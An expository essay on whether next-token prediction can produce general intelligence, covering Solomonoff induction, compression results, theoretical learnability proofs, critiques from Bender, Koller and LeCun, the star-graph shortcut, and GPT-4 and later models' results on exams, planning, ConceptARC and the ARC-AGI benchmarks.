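In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what the best possible predictor would be. It combines the forecasts of every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program, and gives shorter programs more weight. If $q$ is one of these programs and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, the combined probability of a text $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x).$$

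The weights are like the ones that Legg and Hutter later gave to environments in their formula for intelligence.

Suppose there were only two programs. A 3-bit program treats each symbol as a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, and a 5-bit program always gives 1 a probability of 100%. The first starts with a weight of 1/8 and the second with 1/32, so the mixture at first favours the coin program. After ten 1s in a row, the coin program has given the sequence a probability of only 1/1,024, so its weight falls to 1/8,192. The 5-bit program's weight is still 1/32, which is 256 times as large. The mixture now gives another 1 a probability of 99.8%.

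Because the sum includes every program, $S(x)$ is at least as large as any single term, which means that

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

Solomonoff's predictor does worse than any other program by at most that program's length in bits, however long the text is. If a program of a billion bits captured everything predictable about how people write, the predictor would do worse by at most 0.001 bits per token on average over a trillion tokens. This is the strongest mathematical support for Sutskever's argument, because it means that with enough text, an ideal predictor forecasts as well as a program that simulates the writers and their surroundings.

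But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to work through every possible program. The mathematics also guarantees only that the predictor's forecasts would be as good as the simulation's, and doesn't explain how a more limited system might produce them. The predictor is a standard for measuring real systems, and theorists still start from it, as in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026).

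### A text model that compresses images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model that DeepMind had trained mostly on text, could compress images and sound. They cut photographs into small greyscale patches and recorded speech into short clips, fed both to the model as sequences of symbols, and used its predictions to compress them with arithmetic coding. Chinchilla shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4% according to the paper's abstract, or to 48.0% and 21.0% according to its table of results. On either set of figures, it compressed the images more than PNG, a standard image format (58.5%), and the speech more than FLAC, a standard audio format (30.3%).

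Chinchilla's weights did not change during the test. Each patch or clip was only 2,048 bytes long, and the model had to pick up its patterns from the part it had already processed. The model's size or the breadth of its training evidently mattered, because much smaller networks that the researchers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the image files. Random data, which has no patterns to find, did not shrink at all.

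The comparison with PNG leaves out the size of the model. Decompressing the files requires Chinchilla's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was only one gigabyte. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) notes that the result covered only greyscale images, and according to *LUMI* (2026), a text model needs extra machinery to serve as a complete image compressor.

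The result is good evidence that predicting text can produce a general ability to find patterns, including in kinds of data that were absent or very rare in training. It is weaker evidence of understanding. FLAC compresses speech well without representing words, and Chinchilla could likewise have compressed photographs by exploiting how neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, without representing what the photographs showed.

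### Learning from worked steps

Solomonoff's mathematics does not show that ordinary training can find a good predictor. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor will learn to calculate it, at least approximately. The texts must spell out the intermediate steps of the calculation.

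The simple predictors in the proof are linear, meaning that they score each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far and choose the one with the highest score. A single weighted sum with a cut-off can't determine, for example, whether exactly one of two binary digits $a$ and $b$ is 1. But a predictor can do this in two steps, each of which is a weighted sum with a cut-off. It first outputs an extra token $c$, which is 1 if $a + b$ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if $a + b - 2c$ is at least 1. Malach's proof breaks a whole computation into steps of this kind and has the predictor output each result as a token.

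Malach calls the number of extra tokens the "length complexity" of a problem. One hard problem is learning to tell whether an unknown selection from $n$ digits contains an odd number of 1s. When the training data contain only the digits and the final answer, the number of training steps that common learning methods need grows exponentially with $n$. When the data also include worked steps, a linear predictor can learn the problem, and the number of extra tokens it needs grows only as the logarithm of $n$. More powerful predictors can solve some problems with fewer worked steps, but each step is then harder to learn.

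Malach also tested this with a fairly simple network of 775 million weights, which learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that wrote out the whole procedure. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right. Other researchers had measured GPT-4 at 5.3% on the same kind of problem, though GPT-4 usually got more than half of the digits right. The comparison is uneven because Malach's network only did multiplication, but it shows how much the content of the training text matters. The form of the worked steps may matter too. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on correct solutions to shortest-route problems learned long-winded solutions more readily than efficient ones.

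Malach concludes that if any computer program could achieve AGI, then in theory a simple next-token predictor could too, given the right data. This is correct, but the data would have to record the program's intermediate steps. The obvious way to produce those steps is to run the program, and nobody had such a program when Malach wrote. Text on the internet contains many worked solutions but leaves out far more, since people mostly publish conclusions and do much of their thinking silently. The theorem removes the objection that predicting the next token is too simple a task to produce complex abilities, but it doesn't establish that human writing contains enough of the intermediate steps.

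### Bender and Koller's octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression, such as marks on a page, and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply.

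One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The thought experiment combines a prediction about performance with a claim about what words refer to. The prediction has not held up, since language models readily give sensible advice about bears. They learned from the internet, which contains a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only the conversation of two people. The story therefore shows a limit of learning from one telegraph cable, not from text in general.

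The claim about reference is harder to answer. New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) similarly argues against Sutskever that texts come from people thinking about the world, and that the tokens do not contain the world itself. A model might come to approximate people's concepts, but those concepts are not the underlying reality Sutskever had in mind. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, likewise objects that language models predict people, not the world.

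The distinction is real, but it may limit a predictor less than it seems to. Concepts that people use successfully have to fit the world fairly well. A lot of text also consists of tide tables, laboratory measurements and records of chess games, whose patterns don't depend on anyone's opinion. Radford's network even recovered part of what Bender and Koller call meaning, since the mood of a review is part of what its author wants to convey. Still, a system trained only on existing text could check statements during training only against more text, so where people are wrong in the same way, prediction favours repeating the error.

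### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an objection in 2023 that concerns how language models write. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives it in its usual form: if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$,

$$(1 - 0.01)^{100} = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

An error rate of 1% per token would therefore make almost two in three answers wrong. At 1,000 tokens, about one answer in 23,000 would be correct. If this argument were right, models that write one token at a time would almost never produce a long proof or a working program.

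The formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every token, whatever came before, and that a single wrong token ruins the answer for good. Both assumptions are doubtful. Many tokens have acceptable alternatives, and a model can write "that can't be right" and redo a calculation. As an invented example, suppose that a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and that a model on the wrong track has a 20% chance of recovering. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on the right track settles at $0.20/(0.20+0.01)$, or about 95%. If the model could never recover, that probability would fall toward zero.

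*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an answer has departed from a reference answer, and rules out corrections by assuming that later tokens never reduce the distance. That assumption makes sense for copying a phone number, where a wrong digit stays wrong, but not for an argument in which a later sentence can withdraw an earlier one.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case LeCun's formula is too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with an error rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. If the rate starts at 1% and the factor is 1.01, it reaches 2.7% by the hundredth step. The paper does not fit this model to data, but there is a plausible reason for such an effect. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit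 of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them. The paper suggests that a model that has produced a wrong answer may keep making mistakes. We would expect this from next-word prediction, since a document with one mistake is more likely than average to contain another.

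The measurements do not follow the formula well. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines five papers often cited as evidence that accuracy falls steeply with length. In one, accuracy was 59% for multiplying three-digit numbers and 4% for four-digit numbers. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products in the first case and 16 in the second, so if independent errors in those products explained the 59%, accuracy on the four-digit numbers should have been about 39%. But in a test of finding a single fact in a long text, most models did well up to 4,000 tokens, with no exponential decline. Elsewhere, accuracy depended on how many pieces of evidence a model had to combine, not on length itself.

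### A task where training leads to a shortcut

LeCun's formula assumes a model that usually predicts the next token correctly and describes what happens when it writes a long text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that extra software could check such a model's output and backtrack after a mistake. They are more worried that training might fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place, and they designed a puzzle to show how this could happen.

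The puzzle is to find a route on a map shaped like a star. Several arms lead out from a central point, each a chain of numbered points. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and the goal, which is at the end of one arm. The answer lists the points on the route from the centre to the goal. For example, if the centre is 7, the two arms are 25, 8, 31 and 3, 12, 40, and the goal is 31, then the answer is "7, 25, 8, 31".

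During training, the network predicts each token of the answer from the prompt and the correct tokens before it, so it has to learn the following:

1. After "7", predict 25. Two links lead out from 7, so the network has to choose an arm. It can do this by working backwards from the goal, from 31 to 8 and from 8 to 25.
2. After "7, 25", predict 8. Only one link leads out from 25, so the network can look it up and ignore the goal.
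3. After "7, 25, 8", predict 31. The network can look up the only link out of 8.

On a long arm, nearly all tokens are like those in steps 2 and 3. The network soon learns to look up the next link, and the loss on those tokens falls to almost nothing. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. The shortcut works only because training supplies the correct route up to that point.

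The first step remains, and predicting it requires a chain of backward look-ups. If any look-up is wrong, the prediction is no better than a guess, so a network that has learned half of the chain has the same loss as one that has learned none of it. Training works by making small changes that lower the loss, so it gets no signal to guide it toward the full chain. The later tokens could have provided practice in tracing the route, but the network already predicts them with the shortcut.

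Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until they reproduced the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. Some of the networks were transformers, like GPT-4, and some used a different design called Mamba. All of them chose the first step at random, so they solved about half of the two-arm puzzles and a fifth of the five-arm ones. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, as they would if they had learned the shortcut.

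Reversing the answer fixed the failure. When the network writes the route from the goal back to the centre, each step is a single look-up, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. This is still next-word prediction, and it fits Malach's theorem, because the backward route supplies the intermediate steps that the forward answer lacks. Another approach was to hide the correct answer during training and have the network predict all of its tokens from the prompt alone. This blocked the shortcut and worked on some of the easier puzzles, but on most puzzles the networks couldn't learn even the training examples.

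In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that much smaller changes also help. Networks could learn the forward version when some of the answer's tokens were missing or replaced by random ones, when the goal could be any point on the arm, or when the training puzzles varied in size. Frydenlund argues that these changes break the hard first step into easier versions of the same problem. When the goal is only two links from the centre, for instance, the network can learn a short chain before it needs a long one. Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from an unusually awkward puzzle and that we can infer little from it about richer tasks. This is a good reply to any claim that next-word prediction can't produce planning, but none of the changes kept working as the puzzles grew, even though the largest had only five arms.

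It also matters whether the map is in the prompt or in the network's weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that each memorised a single huge star, one link at a time, and practised some of the complete routes. They then had to find the first step towards goals whose routes they had never practised, and did so with up to 100% accuracy on stars of as many as 50,000 points. The networks had represented points on the same arm as similar lists of numbers, so they could pick the right arm by finding the neighbour of the centre that was most like the goal. This arrangement appeared even when the networks trained only on separate links. It is a small, clear case of next-token training producing a representation of the whole from scattered facts, as Sutskever's argument requires, though the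 researchers can't fully explain why it happens.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective so that the network predicted its own next internal state as well as the next token. It then solved close to 100% of the original star puzzles, including ones with seven arms. For a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on ordinary web text, the same method raised the average score on a set of language benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%. The weakness that makes training fail on the star puzzle therefore seems to have done little harm to this small model's handling of everyday language, although these benchmarks hardly test planning.

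### Ideal predictors and trained networks

Solomonoff's predictor would eventually solve the star puzzle, because a short program can find the right arm and doing so lowers the loss. Cao and Vempala have proved something similar for finite networks. Their proof uses a checker, a small program that examines $k$ tokens at a time and is meant to distinguish a model's writing from real documents, for example by flagging faulty arithmetic. If the checker succeeds, the model can lower its loss by giving less probability to whatever the checker flags. If the checker flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin of $\alpha$, the loss per token can fall by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. For a margin of 10 percentage points and $k = 10$, that is 0.00025 (in units of the natural logarithm).

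So if a slightly larger network can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no checker up to a certain size can tell the model's text from real text. If a small checker can recognise correct derivations and the training text contains only correct ones, the model will almost always write correct ones too, within the window. Nobody has to supply the checker during training, as long as one could exist. The network size the theorem requires doesn't depend on the length of the document, which is another reply to LeCun's formula.

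The theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and the running time they may need grows explosively with the size of the window. More importantly, it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The star puzzle shows how this assumption can fail. A small program can easily check whether a route ends at the goal, and Frydenlund notes that a transformer can represent the solution, but training, which changes the weights gradually, didn't find it.

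For other tasks, even perfect training would not be enough. Cao and Vempala illustrate this with their example of prime factors. An ideal predictor with unlimited time could factor numbers of any size, but a network does a limited amount of computation for each token. If factoring large numbers has no fast method, as computer scientists generally assume, every network will fail once the numbers are big enough.

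The training text also limits what a system must learn, because the loss is an average over that text and rare situations hardly affect it. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. On ordinary routes, the turn it rated most likely was legal 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly forced it to take legal but unexpected turns, only 85% of its routes were valid. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions also contained streets that don't exist. The model could therefore predict ordinary routes almost perfectly without an accurate map, although predicting every possible route perfectly would require one.

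## Tests of GPT-4 on the capacities named in 1994

The mathematics doesn't settle how close ordinary training comes to an ideal predictor, so researchers had to test whether GPT-4 had the abilities in the 1994 statement. Within about a year of its release, they had tested it on nearly all of them, often with exams and psychological tests given to people. Its scores ran from the top of the human range to the bottom, and a small change in how a question was asked could change them a lot. Several of GPT-4's best-known failures disappeared in later systems, but those systems also had far more reinforcement learning, so their scores are weaker evidence about next-word prediction.

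### Problem solving: exams written for people

OpenAI tested the version of GPT-4 trained with human feedback on more than 30 exams and exam sections, imitating the conditions and scoring of the real ones. The results were uneven, as a selection of them shows. The percentiles compare GPT-4 with the people who take each exam.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile | Percentile of GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
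|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 169 / 170 | about 99th | about 63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | about 10th |
| SAT, mathematics | 700 / 800 | about 89th | about 70th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | about 54th |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 60 / 150 | 45th to 66th | 4th to 8th |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th to 22nd | 8th to 22nd |
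| AMC 10 (the same contest for younger students) | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th | 10th to 19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

The 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam is too high. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that it came from February sittings, which attract many people who failed the previous July. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises his re-analysis, which put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among July test takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys, but only the 15th among attorneys on the written parts. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score, because the graders hadn't followed the official method. A score of 298 would still be a comfortable pass, but the corrected figures make GPT-4 look like a fairly ordinary new lawyer with weak essays.

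Developers now test their best systems on much harder material. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. AI has also solved problems whose answers were unknown, so leaked answers cannot explain those results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

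### Leaked test questions

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams used to test it, but found that a minority of the questions had appeared in the model's training text. The company therefore scored each exam a second time without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, argues that we have to assume GPT-4 had seen every past bar exam question together with its answer. OpenAI's report describes its check for leaks as covering every exam, so the article is wrong to add that OpenAI's documents don't mention whether the company checked the bar exam. The assumption is harder to dismiss, because the check searched the training text for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. It would miss a reworded question, or a forum thread where students discussed the answer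 without quoting the question.

Comparing a model's results on problems from before and after its training cut-off can reveal leaks that a search for matching text misses. Most of GPT-4's training text was written before September 2021. Shortly after the release, the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy programming problems from Codeforces. It solved all ten from before the cut-off and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a tiny sample, but such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if GPT-4 had solved the older ones through general programming skill.

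Public benchmarks are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training text. In 2022, researchers around the world compiled about 200 tests into BIG-bench. OpenAI later found that parts of it were in GPT-4's training text, so it left those results out. Eisenstein notes that the best psychological tests have the same weakness because psychologists have documented them so thoroughly in print. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, told Eisenstein that testers have to come up with material that looks "unlike anything on the Internet", and should stay wary even then. Researchers can also train small models of the same design on text from which they have removed anything related to the test. This avoids the problem, but these models are much weaker than the one people are arguing about.

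### Reasoning and comprehension

For about a decade, a standard test of comprehension was to ask what a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available", "he" is George, but working that out takes some knowledge of phone calls. GPT-4 got 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of such questions, against about 94% for people. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, an association could still lead it to a wrong answer. It chose Presley when asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. The right answer was Perkins, since Presley's father was not an actor.

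Understanding a story also requires keeping track of what each character knows and intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of false beliefs, hints, irony, misleading statements and social blunders. Because most of these tests were already in print, the researchers wrote new items with the same logic. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on every test except the one on social blunders.

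In a typical item on the blunder test, a visitor tells a friend that the curtains in her new home are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 could explain that the friend would be hurt. But when the researchers asked whether the visitor had known that the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't provide enough information, which the test scores as wrong. The researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that the visitor knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. It had apparently made the inference but wouldn't commit to it, perhaps because human-feedback training had rewarded caution. By contrast, Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants on the original test, but follow-up questions suggested that it simply tended to say that people didn't know things.

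These controls make the study much better evidence than the repaired unicorn drawing that convinced Bubeck that GPT-4 could reason. A few months after Bubeck's paper, the AI researcher Konstantine Arkoudas tried GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and concluded from its poor answers that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". Both generalised from examples they had picked by hand, and Bubeck's group also recorded many failures, including a Sudoku puzzle that GPT-4 could not solve. Their conclusions contradict each other only if a system must be able to reason either on every problem or on none. GPT-4 seems to have reasoned correctly on some problems but not on others that people would consider no harder.

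### What a human test can show about a machine

GPT-4's results on two school mathematics contests illustrate why a score that is informative about a person may not be informative about a machine. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12 but only 30 on the AMC 10, which is the easier contest. A student who left the AMC 10 blank would have scored 37.5, because the contest awards 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left unanswered. The AMC 12 also has only 25 questions, so part of the gap between GPT-4's scores could be luck. But teachers would not expect such a gap from a student, because a person with the skills for the harder contest also has the skills for the easier one.

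Interpreting GPT-4's test results as if they were a person's can overestimate or underestimate its abilities. A law student who passes the bar exam can almost certainly remember what a client asked for yesterday, but GPT-4 passed and could not do this unless someone supplied the earlier conversation. The theory-of-mind study shows an underestimate, since people who fail a test question about a social blunder usually haven't understood the blunder, but GPT-4 had.

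Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, told Eisenstein that it is easy to design a test that gives consistent results but very hard to design one that measures what you want. In 2018 Bowman and his colleagues put together GLUE, a set of language tests. AI systems soon scored above the human level, so the researchers made a harder set, SuperGLUE, and systems passed the human level on that too. Bowman said developers could train intensively for the tests once the contents were fixed.

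Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, prefers to borrow tests from research on animals and children, who can't rely on language or on knowing what an examiner wants. One such test puts food inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of pushing at the wall in front of the food. Cheke's group has built versions for AI agents in simulated worlds. These are good tests of common sense about objects, but a system like the GPT-4 of 2023 can't take them unless the scene is described in words, which brings back the problem of familiar text.

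### Planning: stacking blocks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested planning with a problem that AI researchers have used since the 1970s. Coloured blocks stand in stacks on a table. A hand can pick up one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another block. The task is to write the list of moves that turns one arrangement into another. Suppose red is on top of blue and the goal is blue on top of red. The plan must take red off blue, put it on the table, pick up blue and stack it on red. A program checks that every move is legal and that the plan reaches the goal, so nobody has to judge the answer.

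GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 planning problems after seeing one solved example. Of 50 people with no special training who each tried one problem, roughly three-quarters solved it.

A disguised version of the test was more informative. The researchers kept the rules but changed the vocabulary, so that picking up a block became "attacking" an object and one block being on another became one object "craving" another. Ordinary planning software solves both versions equally well because the names don't affect it, but GPT-4's success rate fell from 34% to 4%. Most of what had looked like planning therefore depended on familiar words about blocks, of which the internet has many examples. Misleading names would confuse people too, but a person who noticed the substitution could write down a translation and then plan as usual, which GPT-4 evidently did not do in any equivalent way.

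GPT-4 was more useful as a source of suggestions. When a checking program identified the errors in each plan and GPT-4 could try again, it solved about 80% of a sample of the ordinary problems, usually within a few rounds. Its weakness therefore came partly from writing its first answer straight out. Eisenstein likewise lists the inability to plan before producing output among GPT-4's limits.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to write out long private reasoning before it answers. Valmeekam and Kambhampati's group found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 moves. By 2026 developers were testing planning in unfamiliar video games, which is much harder because the system also has to discover the rules and the goal.

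### Abstraction: the same idea in different puzzles

Abstraction means recognising the same idea in cases that look different. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell tested for abstraction with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the format of Chollet's ARC. The test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

ConceptARC groups its puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each. This grouping helps test whether a solver has the concept. A solver could get one puzzle about "inside" right without it, perhaps by noticing that the answer always has the colour of the smallest shape. Someone who has the concept should get nearly all 30 right, because the puzzles have little else in common.

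People got 91% of the test grids right. GPT-4 got 33% in a follow-up study that Mitchell's group published in late 2023, even with detailed instructions and a worked example. It received the grids as rows of numbers, which may have lowered its score, since a person given rows of digits would struggle too. The group therefore gave the simplest puzzles as pictures to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. That version solved about a quarter of them, while the text version solved roughly two-thirds and people solved 95%.

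In 2025 Mitchell and other colleagues reported that some later models, including OpenAI's o3, matched people's accuracy when the puzzles came as text. This time the researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. People's rules usually expressed the intended concept, while the models' rules more often relied on surface features that worked for the puzzle at hand, such as the arbitrary numbers used to represent colours. However, a stated rule may not accurately reflect how a model found its answer, so the study is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it might seem.

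### Learning from a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, which AI researchers call in-context or few-shot learning. OpenAI used this ability when it tested GPT-4. Before each question from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects, the prompt contained five questions with their answers, and GPT-4 got 86.4% right. For a benchmark of school science, the prompt contained 25 such examples.

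Such examples may only show the model what kind of document it is continuing, without teaching it anything. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2022, on models older than GPT-4, by replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones. On many classification tasks the models did almost as well as before, so they can't have been learning the task from the answers. The following year Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the examples marked happy film reviews as negative and angry ones as positive. Small models kept using the words in their normal sense, but large ones followed the examples, which means that they were taking a new rule from the prompt.

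Translating a language that is almost absent from the training text is a more demanding test. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea, is one such language. In a 2023 study, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models excerpts from a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences, then had them translate from Kalamang into English. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6. This is quick learning by ordinary standards, although the model has to be given the materials again each time.

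Even in 2023, the evidence that GPT-4 was capable of "learning quickly" was fairly good, but the evidence for "learning from experience" was poor. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience".

### The ARC puzzles, 2019 to 2025

Chollet's original ARC puzzles date from 2019. The median puzzle has three example pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and test takers get two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and solving it should require only what small children know. The organisers, now a foundation called ARC Prize, keep some puzzles secret.

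*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the secret ARC puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3, the 2020 model, scored 0% on a public set, and GPT-4o, a 2024 version of GPT-4, scored 5% on an unpublished set. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best ARC score by any method rose only to about 34%. This was the strongest single piece of evidence that bigger text predictors were gaining skills but not much general ability.

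In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. This raised the score from 5% to 43%, so GPT-4o could often produce the right rule but had no good way of identifying it unaided. Other teams that year changed a model's weights during the test by briefly training it on each puzzle's examples before it answered. The winning team scored 53.5% this way. No model that predicted the output grid directly with frozen weights scored above 11%, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that a model has to adapt to each task and can't just apply what it has stored.

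A model can adapt to new puzzles without changing its weights. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the benchmark, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Like o1, o3 reasons at length in text before it answers, and it can try out and drop rules as it reasons. OpenAI had also trained it on the public practice puzzles, which is allowed but makes the format familiar.

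The organisers responded in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, ARC-AGI-2. At least two members of the public had solved each one. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems reason well only where their training has covered the subject, a limit that doesn't apply to people in the same way. Keeping the puzzles secret stops a model from memorising answers, but the paper also reports that so much material about ARC is now public that a model can still learn the style of its puzzles. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

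Scores on the puzzles have since approached the maximum. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the original set and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% to win the contest that ended in December 2026, which requires entries to run offline. A press release from Chen's team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, notes that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

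### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

The scoring exaggerates that gap somewhat. For each level, it divides a human action count by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns nothing extra. The human figure was at first demanding, because it came from the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

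Even so, the models were playing badly. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, published in The Decoder, gives examples from ARC Prize's review of 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one control rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it did not infer that it had to aim the container before pouring. Both models also kept mistaking new games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. A model that predicts text by finding similar text would be prone to this mistake.

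Scores then rose very quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with different software around the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra made up a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were and its next planned moves. One plan was, in effect, to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract 10 to 2, then shorten 8 to 1. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed them.

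### What the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows about memory

A harness is the software around a model that passes it the current state of the game and sends back its chosen move. Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work Astra could still use on its next move.

With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The harness discards the private reasoning that led to each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, saves that reasoning between moves and summarizes the record of a game when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for both settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under the official harness of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters,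 it also lost the oldest moves. With saved reasoning and summaries, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

A person would also play badly if they forgot all their thoughts after every move and had only a notebook to go by. The low scores were therefore partly due to the test conditions, and ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but not a harness built for the benchmark. This distinction seems right. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built specially for it, and 0% on a game the harness wasn't made for, so most of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the people who built the harness.

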